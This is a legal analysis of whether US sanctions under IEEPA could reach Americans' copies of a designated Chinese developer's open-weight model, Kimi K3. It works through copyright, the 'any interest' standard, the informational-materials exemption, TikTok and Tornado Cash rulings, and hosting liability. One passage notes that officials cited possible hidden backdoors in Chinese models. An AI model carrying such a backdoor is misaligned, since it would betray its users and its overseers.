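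A developer could argue that copyright does protect its weights. Copyright covers compiled programs, even though a machine produces them, and creative selections of material that other people wrote. The developer could say that its weights record thousands of human decisions about what to include and what to reward. The comparison with compiled programs is weak, because a compiler translates instructions that a programmer wrote, while training calculates something that no one had written. The argument from selection is better, but it might protect only the choice of data and not the resulting numbers. Henderson and Lemley's case against protection seems stronger, though no US court is known to have decided the question for a large language model.

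Other kinds of intellectual property are even weaker grounds for finding that Moonshot has an interest in the file. The file cannot be a trade secret because Moonshot published it. Moonshot may hold patents on training methods or trademarks in the name Kimi, and OFAC could block those, but owning a trademark does not give a company an interest in every file that carries the name.

If a court did find a valid copyright, a designation would block the copyright itself, so Moonshot could not sell it to an American or grant one a new licence. It is less clear whether the designation would also block copies. The Copyright Act distinguishes owning a copyright from owning an object that contains the work, which is why someone who buys a novel owns the book but not its copyright. On that basis, Moonshot could own the copyright in K3 without having an interest in the university's copy.

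The government has a good answer to this in IEEPA's blocking clause, which also covers "exercising any right, power, or privilege with respect to" foreign property. If Moonshot owns a copyright in K3, a licence to run K3 is a privilege with respect to that copyright, and an American who relies on the licence exercises that privilege whenever they run the model. The government would not have to prove any foreign interest in the copy. Having downloaded the weights before the designation would not help the user, because the clause covers exercising a privilege as well as acquiring one.

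OFAC's older rules for Cuba define property to include "contracts or licenses affecting or involving patents, trademarks or copyrights" (*31 CFR 515.311*, 2011). The newer definitions omit that phrase, though "contracts of any nature whatsoever" may include these agreements.

The best defence for users is therefore to argue that K3 has no valid copyright, although Moonshot would dislike that argument. If there is no copyright, users need no licence and are exercising no privilege of Moonshot's.

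### How slight an interest can be

If copyright does not give Moonshot an interest in downloaded copies, a weaker connection might, because IEEPA requires only "any interest", which OFAC's rules define as "an interest of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect". Courts have mostly let the government apply this definition broadly.

In *Regan v. Wald* (1984) the Supreme Court upheld limits on Americans' spending on travel to Cuba, under an older statute that uses the same phrase. The Texas district court cited the case for the view that an interest need not be legally enforceable. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), which concerned an Islamic charity in Illinois, the federal appeals court in Chicago held that an interest depends on who can benefit from the assets and control their use, not on who has formal title. In *Holy Land Foundation v. Ashcroft* (2003) the appeals court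 in Washington let OFAC freeze the funds of a charity that raised money for Hamas. The court found that Hamas had an interest in the funds because it stood to receive the proceeds, and said the statute "imposes no limit on the scope of the interest".

That last sentence would help the Treasury a great deal, particularly in Washington, where it is binding precedent, but the facts of these cases are less helpful. Travellers' money went to Cuba, and both charities held funds that OFAC said were for the benefit of people abroad. A university that runs K3 on its own machines sends Moonshot no money and takes no instructions from it. Under the benefit-and-control standard in *Global Relief*, the university has all of the control and nearly all of the benefit.

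*Centrifugal Casting v. American Bank & Trust* (1992) is the main authority on the other side. An American manufacturer had received payment under a letter of credit, which is a bank's own promise to pay a seller, for goods that Iraq was buying. After the United States froze Iraqi assets, the government argued that Iraq had an interest in the money because the manufacturer had broken the contract. The appeals court in Denver disagreed. Iraq itself had not claimed a breach, and the point of a letter of credit is that the seller's right to payment does not depend on disputes between buyer and seller. Pitman distinguished the case in 2023 because Tornado Cash had a regular income from its contracts, whereas in *Centrifugal Casting* the government had in effect invented a claim for Iraq.

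*Centrifugal Casting* usefully suggests that the government should have to identify something the foreign party actually has or claims, and cannot construct an interest on its behalf. If Moonshot has said publicly that small users owe it nothing, it would be odd for the Treasury to claim otherwise.

The Treasury could still point to an indirect benefit. Every American who builds on Kimi makes Moonshot better known, may attract customers to its paid API, and may raise its value to investors. The Florida judge accepted a similar theory for Tornado Cash, in a ruling that no longer stands. According to No BS Bitcoin's *Coin Center's Tornado Cash OFAC Sanctions Lawsuit Dismissed Due to DAO Structure*, he wrote that token holders had "an indirect beneficial 'interest'" because use of the software raised the value of their tokens.

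The theory also has no obvious limit. The Texas plaintiffs observed that a power company profits from hot weather, because people turn on their air conditioning, but has no property interest in the weather. Pitman thought the comparison misleading because the company owns the equipment that produces the power. But the comparison fits K3 fairly well, since the American user owns the equipment and Moonshot gains only as any company does when people like its work. If that kind of gain were enough to create a property interest, a designated car maker would have an interest in every used car it had made.

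### What different licences leave with the developer

How many rights a developer keeps in published weights depends on the licence. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which permits anyone who obtains a copy "to deal in the Software without restriction", including by changing and selling it. The only condition is that copies include the copyright notice and the permission notice. The licence has no fee, reporting duty or termination clause.

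If OFAC designated DeepSeek, the company's remaining stake in an American's copy of R1 would be whatever copyright exists and the right to have its name kept in a text file. The text-file condition might qualify under the sentence in *Holy Land* that places no limit on the interest required, but it would be hard to call the condition a benefit that DeepSeek draws from the copy or a way of controlling it. DeepSeek has given up nearly everything an owner could use, as the Tornado Cash developers had after their ceremony, although DeepSeek did so by granting permission and the developers did so by technical means.

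Moonshot's K3 licence leaves it with more of an interest in the weights, because companies that sell access to models need a separate agreement once their revenue passes 20 million dollars.

A large cloud company that has signed such an agreement has a contract with Moonshot and may owe it money. Contracts, debts and royalties are all on OFAC's list, and *Van Loon* does not help the company because this contract has a party on each side. Designating Moonshot would freeze whatever the company owed and stop it from carrying out the agreement. The company would then hold weights that it no longer had permission to use commercially. It could keep selling K3 only if Moonshot's licence turned out to have no legal force. That is an unsettled point of copyright law, and few companies of that size would risk a sanctions violation by relying on it.

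A start-up that earns five million dollars a year selling access to K3 has no signed agreement with Moonshot and owes it nothing. But under the licence, it will need Moonshot's agreement if it grows past the threshold. OFAC's definition covers interests that are "present, future, or contingent", and a government lawyer would call this a contingent interest. The start-up could answer that Moonshot has only the prospect of a negotiation that may never take place. The closest case is *Centrifugal Casting*, where the government relied on a claim that the foreign party had not made. The start-up has a stronger case than the cloud company, but it could still lose.

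The university doesn't sell access to models, so the threshold doesn't apply to it, however large the university grows. Moonshot's position towards the university is much like DeepSeek's towards a user of R1. The same is true of a company that runs K3 only for its own staff, at least under the clause about selling access. If weights have no copyright, someone who downloads K3 from a mirror and never agrees to Moonshot's terms may not be bound by them.

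The most permissive licence gives a developer's weights the best chance of staying legally available after a designation, because OFAC can block each right that the developer keeps in order to earn money. For existing models, the Treasury's legal position is therefore strongest against big commercial hosts and weakest against people who run the weights for themselves, whatever a court decides about "property" in general.

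### What the tariff ruling changes

This analysis assumes that courts outside the Fifth Circuit will continue to read IEEPA broadly. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, six of the nine US Supreme Court justices refused to do so, holding that the Act's power to "regulate" importation does not include a power to tax it. President Trump had relied on that power to impose tariffs on most of America's trading partners.

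A month earlier, Smith and Toussaint (2026) warned in *Tariffs and sanctions* that such a ruling might also unsettle ordinary sanctions, depending on how the Court wrote it. The Court ruled narrowly, observing that each of the blocking clause's nine verbs describes something a President might do in sanctioning foreigners or controlling Americans who trade with them, and that none refers to raising revenue. Its examples of normal use included a ban on diamonds from insurgents in Sierra Leone. The law firm blog Cleary Trade Watch's *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs* (2026) concluded that most IEEPA sanctions would probably survive.

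An order forbidding Americans to import or use K3 would rest on powers that the Act names. The tariff ruling, *Learning Resources*, does not settle the question about weights, because it concerned what the President may do to foreign property rather than what counts as property, which was the issue in *Van Loon*. The ruling may still influence the answer, because the majority would not read one broad word as granting a large power that Congress had never mentioned, and a court could take the same approach to "any interest".

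Chief Justice Roberts went further in a part of his opinion that only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined. He applied the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress to claim a power of great economic and political importance. He refused to make an exception for emergency statutes or for tariffs' connection with foreign affairs. He also found it significant that no President had used IEEPA for tariffs in half a century. Cleary Trade Watch suggests this reasoning could support challenges to other national-security measures, though it expects judges to remain deferential.

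A user of K3 could try this argument, since no President is known to have used IEEPA to make Americans give up copies of a file that its owner had published for free. But Roberts relied heavily on the Constitution giving the power to tax to Congress alone, and IEEPA's main purpose is to block foreign property. The sums are also much smaller than the four trillion dollars by which the government said the tariffs would cut the deficit, or the 430 billion dollars of student debt in an earlier case under the doctrine.

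The votes are not promising either. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought the doctrine unnecessary, because ordinary interpretation gave the same result, and the three dissenters would have upheld the tariffs. A user of K3 would have a better chance with an argument about the ordinary meaning of "property" and "interest", the kind that won *Van Loon*.

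## Are weights exempt as information or informational materials?

Even if a court accepts that Moonshot has a property interest in the copies of K3 that Americans run, the Treasury would still have to deal with the Berman Amendment's exemption for "any information or informational materials". In their everyday sense, those words cover a file that anyone can download. But Congress had books, films and recordings in mind when it wrote them, and hardly anyone downloads K3 to read the weights rather than use them. No US court is known to have decided whether the exemption covers model weights.

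### From seized magazines to any format

Congress passed the amendment in 1988, after federal officers seized shipments of magazines and books from embargoed countries and the Treasury restricted how Americans could pay for material from Cuba. Judge Carl Nichols recounted this history in his *Memorandum Opinion* (2020) for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *TikTok v. Trump*, a case about the Chinese-owned video app. The original clause listed examples, including publications, films, posters, phonograph records and tapes, and ended with "other informational materials".

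OFAC interpreted "informational materials" narrowly. It excluded original works of art, intangible items such as broadcast signals, and material that did not yet exist when the parties made their deal.

Two early lawsuits over this policy had opposite results. In *Cernuda v. Heavey* (1989), customs agents had seized Cuban paintings from Ramón Cernuda, a collector in Miami. The Treasury argued that original paintings were not informational materials. A federal judge in Florida disagreed, although the statute did not list paintings among its examples. In *Capital Cities/ABC v. Brady* (1990), the television network ABC wanted to broadcast the 1991 Pan American Games from Havana, and OFAC refused it a licence to pay Cuba for the rights. A federal judge in New York upheld OFAC's rules, under which a live broadcast of the games was not exempt, though a book about them would have been.

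Congress responded with the 1994 amendment, which protects information "regardless of format or medium of transmission" and adds artworks and news wire feeds to the examples. The House and Senate negotiators wrote in their report that the exemption was meant to have "a broad scope" and to help information flow "without regard to the type of information, its format, or means of transmission".

The change matters for K3 because its users get it over the internet. Under the pre-1994 rules, the Treasury could have denied the exemption just by calling the download an intangible transmission. It can't do so now. A user of K3 would also point out that Congress listed CD-ROMs, which in 1994 were an ordinary way to sell software as well as encyclopaedias. But Congress did not specify what had to be on the disk. The new phrase exempts information however it is sent, but leaves open whether K3's 2.8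 trillion trained numbers are information.

The executive branch still relies on the exemption when it helps its case. In February 2025 President Trump used IEEPA to authorise sanctions on people connected with the International Criminal Court, and Americans who work with the court sued. A federal judge, in *Order granting PI* (2025), called the President's authority under IEEPA "broad but not unlimited" and cited the exemption as the relevant limit. The U.S. government then argued in its *Governments Reply In Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that the plaintiffs might not face any restriction, because the ban on services had to be read together with the Berman Amendment. That argument would make it awkward for the government to claim in a case about Kimi that a ban on services overrides the exemption, though it could still deny that weights are informational materials.

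### What "fully created" means for the next model

In 1994, Congress left OFAC's rule about unfinished material in place, and the rule still applies. In the Iran regulations, the exemption does not cover materials "not fully created and in existence at the date of the transactions" or the "substantive or artistic alteration or enhancement" of informational materials.

The leading case is *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), in which Judge Anthony Scirica wrote for the federal appeals court in Philadelphia. Ali Amirnazmi, a chemical engineer with American and Iranian citizenship, sold a program called ChemPlan to Iran's state petrochemical company. The company paid $64,000 for a subscription in 1997 and $18,000 for an update the next year, and agreed to a new $270,000 licence in 2008. ChemPlan was partly a database of chemical processes that combined public information with Amirnazmi's own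 analysis. It was also a planning tool that let users change inputs, such as market prices, and see what a product would cost to make. Amirnazmi offered the Iranians customised versions and signed preliminary agreements to supply technology for chemical plants.

A jury convicted Amirnazmi on all but one of the sanctions counts, and he was sentenced to four years in prison. He argued on appeal that the government had not proved his conduct fell outside the exemption. The court held that the government had proved this beyond a reasonable doubt, according to Justia's *U.S. 3rd Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries*. It also upheld the "fully created" rule, reasoning that Congress had known of OFAC's long-standing interpretation and had chosen not to change it, according to LexPlug's *United States v. Amirnazmi*.

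Government lawyers would see an obvious likeness between ChemPlan and K3, because both calculate a new result from what a user types in. A blog note, *Court upholds Iranian trade sanctions* (2011), listed the status of "dynamic" software among the issues in the appeal. But the conviction does not establish that dynamic software can never be informational. Amirnazmi had a continuing relationship with a known customer, to whom he sold updates and offered tailored versions, and he was helping to plan factories. Everyone who downloads K3 gets the same finished file, and Moonshot does nothing further.

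The rule matters most for models that do not exist when sanctions begin. Suppose OFAC designates Moonshot in March, Moonshot publishes a model called K4 in May, and an American downloads it in June. The rule requires the file to be complete by the date of the transaction, and K4 is complete by June. If weights are informational materials at all, K4 would be as exempt as a model released before the designation, and Americans could still download Moonshot's later releases.

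It would bar them from helping to produce that work. OFAC's Iran rules exclude advance payments for unfinished material from the exemption, except for prepaid subscriptions to widely circulated magazines. The exemption would not protect a cloud company that paid Moonshot now for early access to K4, a hospital that commissioned a medical version, or an engineer who helped with the training. Moonshot's paid API would also fall outside it, since each answer is text that doesn't exist when the customer sends the question. The rule separates the published file from the service fairly clearly, although OFAC wrote it with television programmes and book contracts in mind.

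Derivatives are a harder case, because fine-tuning K3 is surely a "substantive alteration". OFAC applied those words so strictly in 2003 that it told the IEEE, an engineers' society that publishes journals, that it needed a licence to edit papers by Iranian authors. Publishers sued the following year, and OFAC then issued a general licence for most publishing work. But the IEEE was editing for its Iranian authors, who benefited, whereas an American company that fine-tunes K3 for its own staff does nothing for Moonshot and has already imported the only thing it needed from China. The company would be at greater legal risk if it owed Moonshot a share of its income from the improved model, because the Iran rules also exclude from the exemption royalties on income from Americans' enhancements of imported material.

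Ordinary licence fees for a finished model may be safer. In *Kalantari v. NITV* (2003), the federal appeals court for the western states held that the Iran embargo did not stop an American from acquiring exclusive rights to Iranian films, because the exemption covered the acquisition. If weights had the same status as films, a large host could argue that its separate agreement with Moonshot over K3 was also exempt. That would weaken the view that sanctions can reach every dealing with the developer. OFAC would reply that a hosting agreement involves support, updates and promotion, which its rules exclude from the exemption, and it would probably be right about many such agreements.

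### Software and the export rules

The statute's exemption does not cover exports that the government controls to stop the spread of weapons or to fight terrorism, or acts that the espionage laws prohibit. OFAC's definition of *Information or informational materials* for the Nicaragua sanctions repeats these limits and applies them only to exports. An American who downloads K3 from a Chinese company is importing it, so the limits do not apply, even if the model is dangerous.

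It could apply to Americans who send weights abroad, for instance by publishing a derivative for anyone to download. They would need to check whether the government controls the export of such weights, which it currently doesn't. The Commerce Department issued a rule in January 2025 controlling the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. The rule did not control open-weight models, as the law firm Perkins Coie notes in *BIS publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion framework*, and the department rescinded it four months later.

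OFAC's Iran regulations limit the exemption more than the statute does. Under 31 CFR 560.210, the exemption does not cover transactions incident to exporting software "subject to" the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the Commerce Department's export rules. Those rules normally cover everything located in the United States, wherever it was made, so a copy of K3 on a server in Virginia would ordinarily be subject to them. But they exclude published software and technology. If open weights count as published, they are not subject to the EAR, and OFAC's clause does not remove their exemption.

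A user of K3 could go further and argue that the clause excluding software subject to the EAR suggests that some other software is exempt, because OFAC would have had no reason to write the exclusion if it thought no software was informational material. Published software is the obvious candidate. OFAC's definition for its narcotics sanctions, in *OFAC 31 CFR 536.306*, supports this inference because the limit there refers to items "not publicly available". The Harvard Law Review essay on Anthropic's models draws a similar parallel between the EAR's treatment of published items and OFAC's exemption, describing both as protections for free access to information.

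The inference is useful but fairly weak. Lawyers often exclude things from a rule merely to be safe, and an item that falls outside an exclusion may still not meet the basic definition. A bag of rice, for example, is not software subject to the EAR, but it is not informational material either. OFAC could also write a different clause for a new programme aimed at Chinese AI companies. It would have more trouble extending the statutory limit to imports, since Congress restricted that limit to exports.

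### The Justice Department's "expressive material"

The text that best supports the government comes from the Department of Justice. In January 2025 the department issued a rule to stop companies from selling Americans' genomes, location histories, medical records and other sensitive data in bulk to buyers in China and certain other countries. President Biden had ordered the rule under IEEPA, so the department had to explain why such data was not exempt information.

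It did this in 28 CFR 202.226, which defines "information or informational materials". The term is "limited to expressive material" and excludes "data that is technical, functional, or otherwise non-expressive". The definition also incorporates OFAC's "fully created" rule. In its example, a company that agrees to build a customised dataset for a foreign buyer is selling something that does not exist yet. If OFAC adopted this definition for a sanction on Moonshot, its lawyers would describe weights as technical and functional data, which would be hard to dispute.

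The department used the preamble, the official explanation printed with the rule, to defend the definition. It argued that the statute's examples, such as artwork, literature and news, all carry expression, and that the drafting history showed Congress cared about the free exchange of ideas. It also argued that Congress had accepted a meaning narrower than the dictionary's by changing some of OFAC's policy in 1994 and keeping the rest. Finally, it argued that IEEPA exists so that the President can deny support to foreign adversaries, and that a very broad exemption would let them use data to do harm that the Act is supposed to prevent.

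A commenter on the draft objected that data is speech under the First Amendment and must therefore be exempt. The department replied that Congress had used the exemption to advance "core First Amendment principles" and had not imported all of First Amendment law into the sanctions statute. By this reasoning, information might have some constitutional protection and still fall outside the exemption. The department cited the "fully created" rule, which lets the government regulate even plainly expressive work, such as an unwritten novel.

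This argument is partly persuasive. Every item on the statutory list is something people read, watch or listen to, and courts often interpret a general term by what the examples listed with it have in common. A court would probably not want a fugitive's bank records or the location history of every American soldier to pass freely to China just because they are "information" in the dictionary sense.

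But the definition is hard to reconcile with the exemption for "any information *or* informational materials". If only expressive materials count, it is unclear what the separate word "information" adds. Technical material can also be a publication. A table of boiling points is technical and functional, but an engineering handbook full of such tables is still a book. The department presumably would not say that the President can ban foreign handbooks, so the exclusion of "technical" data can't be as complete as it sounds.

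Another passage in the preamble would help Moonshot's users. The department explained there that the rule exempts "expressive information", such as health-related research data that individual researchers post online. The rule also does not restrict data that is lawfully public or in unrestricted, open-access repositories. Health measurements are no more expressive than weights, yet publishing them was enough for the department to treat them differently. The department was worried about private sales of secrets to a foreign buyer, which is nearly the opposite of a Chinese company giving its own file to the public.

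### How much weight a court would give the definition

In the preamble, the department argued that its definition deserves deference even after *Loper Bright*, because IEEPA expressly delegates the power to define its terms. It added that its reading was the best one even without deference.

Congress did delegate the power to define terms, but only "as may be necessary for the exercise of the authorities granted", and the Berman Amendment describes what those authorities do not include. If the President could freely define the exempt category, he could shrink a restriction on his own power. Judges are therefore likely to review a definition of that category more closely than they would a definition of "ship" or "bank". According to the law firm Steptoe's *In significant win for digital asset industry the Fifth Circuit invalidates sanctions*, the judges in *Van Loon*, the Tornado Cash case,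 put much less emphasis on OFAC's definition of property and cited the change in the law as they did so.

The "fully created" rule has stronger legal support than the "expressive" limit. OFAC had applied it for years when Congress amended the statute in 1994, and the court in *Amirnazmi* relied on that history. The Justice Department published its "expressive" limit in 2025, and Congress has not re-enacted the exemption since. Under *Loper Bright*, judges give more respect to an interpretation that an agency adopted early and kept.

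Two departments also define the same statutory phrase differently. OFAC's Nicaragua definition lists publications, films and disks after the word "includes", and it neither requires material to be expressive nor excludes functional data. The Justice Department's definition does both, but it applies only to that department's programme on bulk data. If OFAC designated Moonshot under rules like those for Nicaragua, a court would start from OFAC's broader definition. OFAC could copy the Justice Department's wording into a new programme, but Moonshot's users would then ask why the Treasury needed it after three decades without it.

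### Apps, hosting and the word "indirectly"

The TikTok rulings concerned another part of the exemption, the ban on regulating information "indirectly". In August 2020 President Trump ordered action against the app under IEEPA, and the Commerce Department prohibited five kinds of transaction. The first two prohibitions barred American app stores from distributing TikTok or its updates and hosting companies from keeping it running. Two more covered services that deliver its content and network traffic. The fifth barred anyone from using the app's "constituent code, functions, or services" in software developed or accessible in the United States.

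That list looks much like what a ban on K3 would need to cover. Hugging Face distributes the file, cloud companies run it, and firms such as Cursor build earlier Kimi models into their own software.

Judge Wendy Beetlestone stopped all five prohibitions on 30 October 2020 in *Marland v. Trump*, a suit by people who made videos for the app. The government had argued that it was regulating only dealings between businesses. Beetlestone looked at the effect on users. More than 100 million Americans could no longer share videos with each other or with 600 million users abroad if the prohibitions took effect. She accepted that a rule that burdened information only tangentially might be lawful, but said the effect here was "in no way tangential". According to ASIL, she thought the government was ignoring Congress's deliberate choice of the word "indirectly".

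Nichols reached the same result in TikTok's own suit on 7 December, but looked more closely at the government's aims, which were to keep Americans' data from going to China and Chinese propaganda from coming in. He called the prohibitions indirect efforts to control "the flow of information materials", in a passage quoted in *Court Again Enjoins Anti-TikTok Executive Order* (2020) on Eric Goldman's blog. He also rejected the argument that the espionage limit allowed the ban, according to Hogan Lovells' *Court rulings reinforce limitations on sweeping executive orders based on IEEPA*.

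These rulings support the argument that the Treasury could not avoid the exemption by restricting hosts instead of the file. They also answer the technical point that a university in Ohio may not be importing anything when it downloads K3's weights from an American server. If the government forbade such downloads to stop Chinese weights from circulating, it would be regulating the import indirectly.

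The TikTok rulings are less helpful on whether weights are information. Nobody seriously disputed that the videos on TikTok were like films, and both judges protected the app because of what it carried, so neither had to decide whether its code was informational material by itself. A Lawfare analysis of Nichols's first ruling, in September, agreed that the case looked easy at first but doubted that the exemption's text was quite so simple. K3 is a harder case because an American who runs it at home receives no films or messages from China. Only the file crosses the border, so the exemption applies only if the file itself qualifies.

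The Treasury's stated reasons could affect the outcome. If officials said that Chinese models spread propaganda or censor answers about Tiananmen, they would be admitting that a model carries a message, and the case would start to resemble TikTok's. In the summer of 2026, officials and senators cited theft and hidden backdoors. Neither reason depends on what the model expresses, so the government would be wise to keep to them.

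The TikTok rulings also have limited authority. Both were preliminary injunctions, temporary orders based on a judge's view of who will probably win. President Biden withdrew the order against TikTok in June 2021, before any appeals court had ruled on the exemption. The rulings have still had more practical influence than their limited authority suggests. John Costello, who oversaw the creation of the Commerce Department office that examines foreign technology, called the amendment "a proxy for the First Amendment" in remarks published by the think tank CNAS.

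### The prosecution of Roman Storm

A New York judge took a narrower view in a criminal case about published code. Prosecutors charged Roman Storm, a co-founder of Tornado Cash, with conspiring to launder money, run an unlicensed money-transmitting business and violate IEEPA by helping North Korean hackers. Storm argued that the smart contracts and the website for using them were informational materials, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024).

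Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss the charges against Storm in September 2024. She gave her reasons by telephone and did not publish an opinion, so the best account comes from a critic, Coin Center, which had filed a brief supporting Storm. Its article *The disappointing denial of Tornado dev's motion to dismiss* reports that she took the meaning of "informational materials" from OFAC's regulations instead of the statute. Coin Center objected that she had used the statute for the money-transmitting charge and the regulations for the sanctions charge, each time choosing the text that was worse for Storm. It also argued that courts should resolve ambiguities in criminal law in the defendant's favour, which would rule out any deference to OFAC.

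The second objection matters more to users of weights. Judges are reluctant to imprison people based on an agency's definition when the statute's exemption is broader. But the court in *Amirnazmi* applied OFAC's rule in a criminal case, so the objection does not always succeed.

Failla also found that Storm's conduct was far from "the expressive sort of coding" that deserves constitutional protection, because prosecutors had accused him of using code to run a scheme. Jay Clayton, the US Attorney for the Southern District of New York, described the case the same way in his office's *Tornado Cash Founder Roman Storm Knowingly Operated a Money Transmitting Business*, saying that Storm and Tornado Cash "provided a service" for hackers and other criminals. That would distinguish Storm from a student who downloads K3, but less clearly from a cloud company that rents K3 out by the hour.

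On 6 August 2025 the jury convicted Storm of the money-transmitting conspiracy but could not agree on the laundering and sanctions counts, as Willkie's *Tornado Cash cofounder convicted of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting* (2025) reported. Prosecutors want to retry him on both. Failla has set the retrial for 26 April 2027, and in August 2026 she had not yet ruled on his request for an acquittal, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). An appeal could produce the first appellate decision on whether the exemption covers published software that nobody sold or customised.

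### Three ways to classify a weight file

A court that treated K3's weights as a publication would rely on the fact that Moonshot completed a work and released the same files to everyone, with documentation, on a public page. Congress exempted "any information" in any format. Its list of exempt materials includes phonograph records, whose grooves nobody can read without a machine, and this weakens the objection that nobody can read weights directly.

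The comparison fails at one point, though, because a record player reproduces a performance that somebody gave, while K3 mostly produces sentences that nobody had written. Models can recite some passages from their training data, but people don't run K3 for that. A defender of this reading would have to say that the information in the file is what the model learned, just as a tide table contains what its compiler learned about the sea. That claim is reasonable, and researchers do examine weights to find out how models work.

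If the court accepted this argument, Americans could download K3 and K4, keep them and publish mirrors after Moonshot's designation. OFAC could not stop Hugging Face from storing the weights, but it could still stop payments for the API, advance contracts and custom training.

If the weights are a *functional tool*, nearly all of this protection disappears. Moonshot's technical report and documentation would remain exempt, and the source code that people read to learn from might too, but the weight file would not. The Justice Department's definition supports this reading, as does the fact that nearly every commercial user wants K3 for the work it does. OFAC could then forbid Americans to import the file, and the exemption would not stop it from forbidding them to hold or use copies they already had.

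If usefulness removed material from the exemption, as this reading suggests, the President could ban much of the world's technical literature. A spreadsheet of chemical prices is a tool for someone planning a factory, and so is a foreign textbook on welding. The government would need a test that excludes weights from the exemption but not textbooks. It might argue that a person must understand a textbook before using it, while a computer executes weights without human understanding. That is probably the best distinction available, but the statute contains no such test, even though Congress knew about software in 1994.

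A judge may well conclude that the file is a mixture. The Justice Department faced a smaller version of this problem with metadata, such as the location stored in a digital photograph. It exempted metadata that ordinarily accompanies expressive material or is needed to transmit it, but kept its power over unrelated data that somebody might attach to a picture to smuggle that data out. Nobody can divide K3 this way, because researchers study the same numbers that companies use to write software.

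The court would instead have to distinguish between uses of the weights. Publishing, downloading and studying them would be exempt, but a company that ran them for paying customers would be selling a service that OFAC could regulate. Failla's distinction between writing code and operating a scheme favors this division. The host would answer that by banning anyone from running K3 commercially, the Treasury would indirectly regulate its import, because far fewer people would import it. Under Beetlestone's approach, the court would ask whether that effect is more than tangential. It might not be, since everyone could still obtain the file and run it for themselves.

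Of the three outcomes, the mixture seems the most likely, though for a bare download the statutory text better supports the publication reading. The government's case gets stronger as the activity moves from copying a finished file towards selling its use. In a criminal case, the government would also have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the conduct fell outside the exemption, as it did against Amirnazmi with evidence of subscriptions, updates and plans for chemical plants. Prosecutors would have no comparable evidence against a university that had downloaded K3 once and never written to Moonshot.

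## Which acts of hosts and users would count as dealings

A designation restricts Americans' conduct as well as the property they hold. Even if a court ruled that Moonshot had no property interest in the copies of K3 on American disks, Americans still could not work for Moonshot or accept its work. The legality of hosting or using K3 therefore depends largely on whether the host or user is doing something for Moonshot or only with its files.

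OFAC writes separate rules for each sanctions programme but reuses most of the text. The rules for its programme against malicious cyber activity, in the Federal Register's *Cyber-Related Sanctions Regulations* (2022), are a useful model because they implement the executive order under which OFAC first designated Tornado Cash. Rules for a programme aimed at AI developers would probably be much the same, though OFAC may interpret similar words differently in different programmes.

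### Services to and from a blocked person

US persons may not make any contribution, or provide any funds, goods or services, "by, to, or for the benefit of" a blocked person, or receive any from one. OFAC does not define "services" but gives examples, including legal work, accounting, brokering, transport and public relations, and adds "or other services". Because "contribution" covers gifts, a service can be prohibited even if it is free. Free file storage or a few hours of unpaid debugging for a blocked developer could count.

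Under *31 CFR 578.405* (2022), the ban covers work done in the United States, or by US persons anywhere, if it is on behalf of a blocked person, for its benefit, or "with respect to" its property interests. It also covers services that US persons receive if a blocked person performs them or directs someone else to. US persons may not negotiate with a blocked person or enter into contracts that it has signed. According to a commentary on *OFAC Libya 31 CFR 570.405*, the equivalent provisions that OFAC issued before 21 January 2022 were titled "Provision of services", and later ones add "and receipt". The addition matters for American customers of a Chinese developer's API, who only receive a service.

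Most disputes over open weights would concern the phrase "for the benefit of". A broad reading could cover any popular use of a model, since popularity helps the developer. But the rule on charitable contributions contains something close to a definition. It says that "for the purposes of this part", a contribution is for a blocked person's benefit if someone makes it by, to or in the name of that person, or of anyone acting for it or under its ownership or control. A contribution made in an attempt to evade the ban also counts. An American who publishes a copy of K3 under their own name meets none of these conditions. The government could reply that the definition appears in a section about charity, and that it lists some contributions that count without excluding others. A court might still prefer this definition to a reading with no limit.

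The cyber rules have no exemption for informational materials. Their exemptions cover personal communications that transfer nothing of value, American intelligence work and some NASA activities. This omission should not hurt users of weights, because the prohibitions apply only "except to the extent provided by statutes", and the Berman Amendment is a statute.

### Half-owned companies, innocent mistakes and foreign firms

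The restrictions on a blocked person also cover any company that person owns at least half of, even if OFAC has not listed the company itself. Since its *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014), OFAC has added together the stakes of different blocked owners, so a company is covered if two listed firms each own 25 percent of it. The rule also applies to indirect ownership. If Moonshot were listed and owned half of a subsidiary, which in turn owned half of a sales company, Americans could not deal with either company, even though Moonshot's share of the sales company would be only a quarter.

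The rule does not extend to a listed company's owners, so listing Moonshot would not block its investors. Nor would it block a company just for using Moonshot's model. But the rule could block a developer that OFAC never named. If the venture-capital partnerships that OFAC listed in October 2026 together owned half of an AI start-up, an American platform hosting the start-up's models would have a blocked customer.

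OFAC does not have to show that a platform knew of a designation. The prohibitions bind each person from the day they have notice of it, and publication in the Federal Register counts as notice to everyone, including people who have not read it.

The case closest to model hosting concerns Apple's App Store. In February 2015 OFAC designated SIS d.o.o., a Slovenian software company that sold apps there, as part of a steroid-trafficking network. Apple checked its developers against the sanctions list the same day, but its software failed to match "SIS DOO" in Apple's records with "SIS d.o.o." on the list. Apple took two years to notice, although it also had the company's address and the name of its listed owner. It agreed to pay 466,912 dollars, according to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019), when the statutory maximum was more than 74 million. OFAC started from half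 of the 1.15 million dollars that customers had paid for the apps, because Apple had reported itself and the case was not egregious, and then reduced the sum further. OFAC called Apple's conduct reckless because of how long the failures had lasted. This affected the amount Apple paid, but Apple would have been liable even if it had not been at fault.

OFAC objected to Apple's hosting the apps and allowing downloads, as well as to its payments. That should worry any platform with a page for a listed developer. But Apple also had a contract with SIS and paid it every month, and OFAC did not say whether it would have acted against free hosting alone. OFAC brought the case under a narcotics statute, not IEEPA. Because Apple settled, no court considered whether the apps were exempt information.

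A foreign company that runs K3 on its own foreign servers for foreign customers, with no American staff or suppliers, would not break these rules. The foreign branch of an American company would break them by doing the same, but a separately incorporated foreign subsidiary would not. A foreign firm could still be liable for causing a violation if, for instance, it asked an employee in California to approve a payment to Moonshot.

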